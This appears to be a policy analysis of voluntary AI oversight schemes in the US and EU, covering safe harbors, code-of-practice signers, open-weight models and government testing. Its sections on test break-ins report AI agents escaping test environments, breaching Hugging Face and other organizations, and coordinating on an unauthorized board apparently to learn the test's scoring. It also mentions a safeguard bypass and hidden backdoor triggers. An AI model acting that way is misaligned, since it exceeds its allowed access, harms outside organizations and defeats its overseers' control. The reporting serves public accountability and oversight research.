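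On June 26, the government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that both sides had confirmed the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

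By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department had taken a model off the market even though its own testers considered the original safeguards strong.

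Anthropic also committed to giving the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assigning staff to work alongside government testers, setting aside computing power for government research and sharing its threat reports before publication. It described these commitments as building on nearly two years of cooperation, but it announced them on the day the ban ended, so it is hard to say how voluntary they were.

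The suspension affected a developer that had joined, so it was not a penalty for staying out. The government acted on Amazon's findings, not on CAISI testing, so a developer without a testing agreement could presumably have received the same order. But that developer might have needed more than eighteen days to satisfy officials it had never worked with, which is a reason to join. Another developer might conclude from Anthropic's experience that cooperation offers little protection.

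Twelve days after the directive, The New York Times reported on the pressure on Meta. The Next Web wrote that, after the Anthropic order, the invitation to submit models for review looked like the milder end of a range of measures. Meta would have had good reason to see it that way too.

### Whether the June order is really voluntary

The law firm Ropes & Gray advised clients that companies could come to feel they have to follow the June executive order, though it is voluntary. Voluntary frameworks that most of an industry joins tend to become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a reasonable company. Plaintiffs might then cite a developer's refusal to join as evidence against it in a negligence case. The firm also expected that developers that stayed out might face informal pressure and damage to their reputations.

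Ropes & Gray also listed several drawbacks of joining. The criteria for a "covered frontier model" are classified, so a developer may not know beforehand whether its model qualifies. The confidentiality terms for early access were still to be negotiated. If a developer also shared information about software vulnerabilities through the clearinghouse the order set up, someone might later obtain it by subpoena.

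The lawyers wrote before the agencies had drawn up the framework, so this was a forecast. If they were right, declining will have worse consequences for careful and careless companies alike. Strong official pressure could then bring in nearly every company, as the large goodwill gain does in the five-firm example, and membership would be a poor sign of care.

### Are the companies that joined safer?

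The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index. Its expert reviewers grade developers in areas such as risk assessment, safety planning and governance, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Developer | First confirmed agreement with CAISI or its predecessor | FLI grade, December 2024 | FLI grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
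| Anthropic | August 2024 | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | D+ | C |
| xAI | May 2026 | D− | D |
| Meta | None confirmed | F | D |

In the December 2025 edition, the two companies that joined in 2024 had the highest grades. This looks like favorable selection, but it could easily be a coincidence, since two companies picked at random from the five would have a one in ten chance of being the top two.

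The comparison is also partly circular, because companies earn credit on the index for letting outsiders test models before release, so a testing agreement could itself raise a company's grade. In December 2024, four months after OpenAI signed, it had the same grade as Google DeepMind, which had not signed, and it pulled ahead only later. OpenAI may have become more careful or published more about what it was already doing, or the reviewers may have judged it by different criteria.

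This problem doesn't affect the companies that signed in May 2026, since FLI had graded them before they joined. Google DeepMind had a C and xAI had a D when they signed. Meta also had a D but did not sign then, so the grades do not explain why xAI joined before Meta. FLI's index does not include Microsoft or Nvidia.

The best of these companies received only a C+, and the reviewers mostly assessed policies and disclosures, which may not match what companies do internally. If the riskiest developers are those with the most capable models, they were probably already in the scheme. Anthropic, one of the first two companies to join, claimed in June 2026 that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model.

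### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, when they broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

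Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that Mythos 5 was one of the models involved.

Meta disclosed a similar breach on August 5. A letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) summarizes what Meta and the press had reported. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard hacking test, which the company Irregular was running for Meta. Irregular had failed to block internet access because of a misconfiguration, and the model exploited a security flaw to break into an outside organization's systems. The senator asked whether Meta had notified any federal agency and called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

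These incidents could mean that the greatest danger comes from companies that have already joined the voluntary schemes. OpenAI and Anthropic had had testing agreements with CAISI for nearly two years. But those agreements cover model evaluation, and the breaches happened during tests that the companies or their contractors ran. Even if CAISI had measured each model's hacking ability perfectly, it would not have known that someone had left a test environment connected to the internet. The White House accord is more relevant because it deals with internal controls, but the companies signed it after the breaches.

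Other developers may also have had similar breaches and not reported them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's disclosure followed on July 30 and Meta's six days later. OpenAI's revelations led to a wave of similar admissions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The timing suggests that publicity, or a search of old records it prompted, had more to do with the disclosures than any agreement with CAISI. Meta, which had no confirmed agreement, also disclosed its breach.

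A developer that has reported no breach may have had none, missed one or kept quiet about one. As with the chemical companies in Responsible Care, more careful reporting can make a developer look worse. Developers that run more agents on harder hacking tests will also tend to have more accidents, even if they are no more careless than others.

Companies now have more reason to keep quiet about their failures. After OpenAI's disclosure, 15 Republican state attorneys general told it to preserve documents and said it might have broken consumer protection laws. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If that allegation is even roughly right, one of the country's most closely watched developers had many failures beyond that attack. The safe harbor in *Frontier AI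 Auditing* would reduce penalties for companies that report their own failures, but the public terms of the federal schemes do not.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

In 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies made the commitments that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

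Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company might guard its weights well without saying so, perhaps for security reasons, and outsiders could not tell it from a company that does nothing. A high score has limits too, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about a year after the study came out. The attack doesn't show that OpenAI had broken the 2023 commitments, which did not specifically cover keeping agents contained during tests.

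OpenAI has taken a step under the newer accord that should be easier for outsiders to check. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and speak to the staff responsible. Apollo will examine whether the models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it. OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord as one reason for the agreements. The evaluators have not yet reported their findings.

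Meanwhile, CAISI has become less able to check anything. According to an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast on November 8, it has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent director, and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

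Without published results, a careless developer risks much less by signing, and customers can infer very little about its safety from its signature.

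## Who signed the European Union's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest working example of a scheme that gives developers legal relief for accepting oversight. A developer can refuse the code and still sell its models in Europe, but either way it has to obey the AI Act, the binding law behind the code.

### The duties and the code

A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks. Under the guidelines summarized in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes roughly that many operations. Since August 2, 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, has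 had to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have heavier duties, because the Act presumes that such models match the most advanced ones and pose "systemic risk". These developers must notify the Commission, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

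Independent experts wrote the code, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk, so it may not apply to many of the companies that signed.

### What signing brings

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who follow the code will have a lower "administrative burden" and "more legal certainty and trust" than those who prove compliance in other ways. The Commission also promised "streamlined compliance" in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). It intends to focus on checking whether signers follow the code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the matters the chapter covers.

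Signers also got a year of leniency. Until August 2, 2026, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, would treat a signer that fell short as acting in good faith. This had limited value because the Commission could not fine anyone before that date. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signers could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signers can also influence how the rules develop through a taskforce that advises the AI Office and contributes to its guidance. They held its first meeting on January 30, 2026, according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter 16 February 2026* (2026).

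A developer that doesn't sign the code must show that it complies through "alternative adequate means", and the Commission decides whether those means are adequate. The law firm Paul Weiss noted that, under the Commission's guidelines, such developers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

The relief is much narrower than the immunity in the early version of California's SB 813. It does not remove any duty under the Act, stop an injured person from suing, or affect other EU laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into X, the social network that carries xAI's chatbot Grok. Manipulated sexual images, possibly including images of children, had appeared on the platform. xAI had signed the code's safety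 chapter the previous year.

### Signers and refusers

The Commission's list on September 9, 2026, had 21 full signers.

| Position | Developers | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo | By following the code |
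| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI | By following the code on safety, and by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Refused | Meta | By other means |
| Not listed | All Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | By other means, for any covered model they offer in the EU |

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Kroet (2025) reported. xAI criticized the parts it did not sign as "overreach", according to TechInformed, which also noted that the first list of signatories had no Chinese companies.

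Neither Meta nor xAI had changed its position by September 2026, and there were still no Chinese signers. In July 2026 Meta signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, as PPC Land reported. About 190 organizations had signed that code by the end of the month. Meta is evidently willing to sign a European code when the terms suit it, so its 2025 refusal was probably about the terms of the earlier code.

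At least a few companies have also left the list since the first day, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26. The Commission's list does not include the reasons. A company might have closed, merged with another or concluded that it had no covered model, and none of these would be much evidence about its safety.

### What a refusal reveals

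A developer that declines to join the American schemes avoids the examination, but one that declines to sign the European code must still meet the same duties as a signer. Whether a developer signs the code therefore mostly reflects how much it values the relief that signing brings.

Suppose that following the code costs a developer *C* a year and proving compliance in another way costs *A*. Declining also adds *P* to what it expects to lose through investigations and fines. It signs if

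*A* + *P* > *C*.

A developer that thinks the code demands more than the law does, as Kaplan complained, will have a high *C*. A developer with a large legal department may have a low *A*, since it can make its own case to the Commission. Neither trait has much to do with how dangerous the developer's models are.

xAI's choice shows that the sum can differ from chapter to chapter. If it had wanted to hide poor safety practices, the safety chapter would have been the obvious one to refuse, but that was the one it signed. Copyright and documentation seem to have bothered it more. On safety alone, Meta was the only large American developer that was eligible for the chapter and publicly refused it.

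Both worries about opt-in schemes are smaller here, because a careless company that signs does not escape liability and a dangerous one that refuses is still under supervision. But a careless company could still gain by signing if the Commission trusted signers without checking them. *A* would be high for a company that could not easily prove that it complied, because signing would spare it from having to do so.

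*P* may also reflect pressure. When Meta refused to sign, a Commission spokesperson warned that companies using other means to comply "risk facing increased regulatory scrutiny", according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If the accusation was right, some of the signatures are evidence of *P* rather than of enthusiasm for the code or confidence in meeting it.

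### Are the signers different?

The companies that signed are not clearly more exposed to fines than those that refused. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore owe €3 billion. If signing makes fines smaller, Meta, which refused, had far more to gain than Anthropic or Mistral, which signed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also very large, and they signed.

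Open release distinguishes the companies that signed from those that did not somewhat better. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, all made their names in AI partly by publishing model weights. But Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs have also published weights, and both signed. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, which makes the code less useful to them, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Kaplan's published objections concerned legal uncertainty and overreach, so there is no good evidence that Meta refused because of open release.

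FLI's safety grades from December 2024, seven months before the code appeared, fit favorable selection well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which later signed in full, had the highest grades. xAI, which signed in part, came next, and Meta, which refused to sign, came last. If these five outcomes had been assigned to the companies at random, they would have matched the order of the grades this well about one time in twenty.

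This is suggestive, but both the index and the code favor companies that disclose a lot. A company that dislikes disclosure could do badly on the index and refuse the code even if its engineers are careful. Meta is also the only large American developer that has refused the whole code, so the pattern could change if that one company signed.

The record of break-ins during testing suggests the opposite. Anthropic's count of such cases has reached four, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, has mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Three of those four developers signed the full code, but the difference may again come from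 harder tests or fuller reporting.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year, the AI Office mostly held technical discussions with developers about their safety practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these discussions as the Commission's preferred first tool and says that most of the relevant developers had signed the code. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, get access to models for testing, require changes and impose fines. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

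It first used these powers about three weeks later. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but the news site Euractiv had already reported them on August 26.

One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked how they protected models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice and how they monitored models after release. The other set, on copyright, went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

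Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, so 30 may be closer to the total for both groups.

The Commission seems to have chosen which developers to send safety questions based on their earlier contact with it, rather than on whether they had signed the code. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers did not receive the questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A developer that refused to sign but talked to the AI Office may therefore have avoided a formal request that a signer with less contact received.

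Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, thinks the requests also show that the AI Office expects a developer to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If so, the code has become the standard even for companies that refused it. Refusing would then save a company little work, and Meta's complaint would have proved partly correct.

It is not yet clear whether companies that refused to sign face more scrutiny, as the Commission warned they might. The Commission did not at first name the companies that received its requests. Virkkunen has since confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, so both signers and non-signers received requests. Meta, Google and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

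The best-documented scrutiny has fallen on two signers, OpenAI and Anthropic. On November 6, the Commission sent them a second round of questions about models that had escaped their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said these did not give the Commission a complete picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

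Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which FLI publishes, adds that the Commission asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices in response, and about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. Signing did not protect either company from detailed questions after an accident. It may have made the questions friendlier, but outsiders cannot compare them with the questions a company that refused to sign would have received.

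Punto Informatico called the October inquiries an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still described an investigation as a possible next step. The Commission had not announced any fines by late November.

Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the break-ins because they happened during testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during tests but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Companies might challenge this reading in court. If they won, the Act would not cover some of the most serious incidents, whether or not the developer had signed the code.

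In November several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders in an open letter, which Uuk summarizes, to use the full range of enforcement powers. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Responsible Care had the same weakness in the 1990s, when chemical companies graded their own progress. The Commission can do more than a trade association could because it can test a model itself. If it seldom does so, a careless company could sign the code at little risk.

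## Developers that release their model weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, while a regulator needs a company's cooperation to examine a closed model thoroughly. But open-weight developers are harder to certify than closed ones, because certification mostly concerns how a company controls its model, and it gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

### What an open-weight developer cannot promise

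According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes its weights permanently loses control of the model. It cannot recall copies that others have shared or are running on private systems.

Ball lists seven tasks that a governance scheme should encourage. An open-weight developer can do four of them as well as any other developer: check its training data for security problems, research ways to control its models, publish information about them and let the government test them before release. It usually cannot watch for illicit requests or report how people use the model, and it cannot guarantee that the model will resist jailbreaks. An auditor who required all seven tasks would fail even a very careful open-weight developer.

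Some open-weight developers also run their models on their own servers for customers, where they can monitor use as a closed company does. If a scheme certified individual products, it could approve that service while unmonitored copies of the same model circulated elsewhere. Certifying the whole company, as Ball prefers, would make the auditor consider those copies.

Penalties also affect open-weight developers differently. Under Ball's plan, a private body can withdraw a careless developer's legal protection, which gives a closed developer a reason to improve its safeguards. An open-weight developer that lost its protection could improve the safeguards on its next model, but it could not recall or fix the one it had already published.

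### Negligence law and separate standards

Ball argues that ordinary negligence law would come close to strict liability for open-weight developers, who would have to pay for harm however careful they had been. Someone suing for negligence usually points to a precaution that would have prevented the harm but that the defendant didn't take. If a criminal used a model to break into hundreds of companies, a closed developer could produce records showing that it monitored its customers and banned the suspicious ones, but an open-weight developer would have no such records. If courts expected every developer to monitor its users, open-weight developers would lose all of these cases, and they could take reasonable care only by not publishing their weights.

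This assumes that courts would judge open models by what closed developers can do. A court might instead ask whether the decision to publish was reasonable, given the developer's tests and what similar models already allowed people to do. It might also blame whoever removed the safeguards. Careful open-weight developers could then win some cases.

Ball proposes separate standards for open models. These would have to concentrate on what a developer does before release, such as testing a copy with its safeguards removed or leaving dangerous material out of the training data. It is uncertain how much such measures achieve. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports on a case from November 2026. Colville says Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had removed dangerous cyber-related data, but that its model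 still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark. A model that is very good at hacking might therefore be certified under a standard that requires developers to filter their data.

Separate standards could also affect who joins. If the standard for open-weight developers were easier to meet, a developer with poor monitoring could publish its weights and get the same safe harbor for less work. Few companies would give away their main product for that reason, but the easier standard might sway one that was undecided about publishing.

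### Whether relief is worth more to these developers

The harsher the law is on open-weight developers, the more they gain from protection. The open-weight firm in the five-firm example expected to pay damages of $60 million a year, and the shield would have saved it $48 million of that. It stayed out because reviewers had a 90% chance of making a serious finding against it. If reviewers used a separate standard and that chance fell to 2%, the firm would gain $24 million a year from joining, three times as much as the careful large firm would. It would join as long as the chance stayed below 14%.

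If courts were more lenient, the firm might expect to pay only 20. The shield would then save it 16, less than the 20 it would spend on compliance, so it would not opt in even if it were sure to pass.

Ball's safe harbor would especially suit these developers because it covers misuse by other people, and most harm from a published model would involve someone else running it. But victims might seldom be able to sue, because the developer has no log of what an attacker does with a copy on his own computer, and the victim may never learn which model he used. The safe harbor would probably help rich American companies that publish weights the most, and do very little for Chinese ones that American courts can hardly reach.

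Protecting an open-weight developer is riskier for the public than protecting a closed one. A closed developer that becomes careless after joining can still correct its mistakes when an auditor notices them. An open-weight developer takes nearly all of its precautions before release, so moral hazard would mainly affect the decision to publish, and a yearly audit might not happen until months after that decision.

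### The exclusion from the August 2026 framework

On August 4, 2026, officials described the framework under the June executive order to a group of AI companies. People familiar with it told CNN that the pre-release review would cover only the most powerful closed models. According to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026), it would leave out open models "at least for now". The White House did not answer CNN's request for comment, and all accounts of the exclusion come from unnamed people.

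*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for open models made by American companies. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies the government would not test Chinese open-weight models under the framework either. Both accounts would be true if the framework left out every open model. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that an open model might face review later if its capabilities jumped.

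Submitting a model is voluntary under the framework, so an "exemption" mainly frees open-weight developers from official pressure to take part. It may also stop them from volunteering. Nolan (2026) found in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

A review before release would be more useful for open models than for closed ones. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could switch the model off and train a new filter. If testers found a similar problem in an open model after release, the developer could publish a better version but could not replace the copies people already had.

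The administration's reasons appear to have been economic. An AFP article in The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, suggested that the exemption was probably meant to help the United States compete with China. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that open models help make AI more secure, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Each executive's position suits his company, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model and Anthropic competes with cheap open models.

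Nolan writes that the exclusion could help open-weight developers trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. They would avoid a delay of up to 30 days and the reported limits on employees' access to a model while the government holds it. Nolan also reports that some people in the industry fear customers will prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved".

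The first reading seems more likely for most private customers. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune that companies choose Chinese open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. DoorDash, for example, plans to use them for routine analysis and keep its most sensitive work with an American provider (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). A customer who wants a cheap model for routine work has little reason to care whether the NSA has reviewed it. Because the framework is unpublished, customers may not know which models the government has examined.

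Government approval could matter more to federal agencies, and to the hospitals and community banks that the June order is meant to help with cybersecurity. If those buyers came to expect a review, American open-weight developers would have a reason to want one but no clear way to get it. Careful developers among them could not use the framework to distinguish themselves from careless ones.

### How far open models trail closed ones

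An oversight scheme that excludes open-weight models misses less risk if those models are far behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated a gap of three months and about 7 points.

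In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Its staff gave models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The staff also had models attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task they thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, but UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

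Other measurements put open models further behind. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the leading American models across five subjects. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. The post also warns that outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which lowers their scores and makes the gap look larger.

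UK AISI's estimate compares GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had measured. It warned that open models might not repeat those jumps at the same pace. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest estimate, from October 2026, which puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch used a different method, so its estimate does not show that the gap has grown since July.

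Reviewing only closed models would therefore give defenders roughly four to eight months' warning of what anyone will be able to download. Companies with early access would have slightly longer, since researchers measure the gap from a closed model's release. The remaining risk depends on how many security holes people fix in that time. Large technology companies may need only weeks to fix theirs, but a small hospital that rarely updates its software may still be exposed when the open model is released.

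### The case that open release lowers risk

Supporters of open models argue that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Attackers can already use older open models, or try to trick stronger closed ones into helping, so a new release may add little to what they can do. Ball favors open models because of this kind of comparison. Defenders include thousands of organizations that cannot afford the best closed models or are not allowed to send their data to another company. Pierre Stock of Mistral, a French open-weight developer, told CNN that companies can use an open model to build cybersecurity defenses that fit their needs, and that regulated industries such as finance are especially keen on this.

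The cost difference can be large. A Security, an Israeli company, had seven models search for flaws it had planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, the most of any model, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw. The closed models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, cost $9.54 to $31.85 per flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. These costs exclude several parts of a full scan. The DeepSeek model strayed from its assigned task more often than the others.

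An organization that has downloaded a model also cannot suddenly lose access to it. When the government suspended Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's trusted partners lost a tool for cyber defense for at least two weeks. Outside researchers can also study an open model's inner workings, and UK AISI's model transparency team relies on access to weights for some of its work.

This argument is strongest if defenders act on what an open model finds before attackers do. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners to give defenders a head start, whereas an open release reaches both sides on the same day. Low prices help attackers too. The argument also works better for hacking than for biology, because a company can often fix a software flaw in days, but nobody can protect a population from a new disease that quickly.

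### Testing without the developer's consent

A government can test a model whose weights are public even if the developer has not opted in to oversight. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It repeated some of Z.ai's own tests to check that it had set the model up properly. CAISI did not use Z.ai's online service, so the company could not watch the tests or change the model's answers.

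In one evaluation, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when given ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison did.

CAISI had been evaluating Chinese models in this way since 2025. Its first report, that September, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In December it reported the results of testing Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks. The model solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. The gap was smaller in software engineering, where it scored 56.2% against GPT-5's 63%. CAISI also found that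 the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 was broader. CAISI chose nine benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them were not public. It combined the scores with a method used for school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two. On a private software test that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

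The most recent published evaluation appears to be *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 23, 2026, updated August 12). One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never gained full control of the target, which the best closed models did in about 20 of the 41 cases. In a simulated 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, though the simulation had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The estimate of its overall hacking ability is rough because it comes from a single benchmark.

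Such tests may still understate the danger. CAISI ran the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which presumably required their developers' help. It left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, although it could have removed them without asking anyone and acknowledged that others could remove them too.

Testing without consent also depends on the government's willingness to test and publish. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026. Two reports on Chinese models still came out in July, so the restriction may not have covered them, but CAISI has announced little since. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the news item on its home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI's official duties include evaluating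 the AI systems of American adversaries and looking for hidden backdoors. Its testing is also limited by equipment. NIST has asked private companies whether they could host open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*.

### What tests of a published model miss

Testers who download a model get no record of how the developer trained it, and they cannot ask what data the company used or what problems it found. A model could also behave normally in tests but differently in response to a particular phrase or situation, and testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it. In a joint report on Chinese models in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the models' behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committee was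 arguing for an American alternative to these models and put part of its case in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot fully check the warning.

Outside tests also miss what happens inside the company. Testing a finished model could not have revealed the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched Chinese developers' technical papers for similar events. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed and sometimes crashed the company's own systems, but none reports a break-in at another organization. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and many of the developers withhold details of their internal safety tests, so the lack of reported break-ins is weak evidence that none happened.

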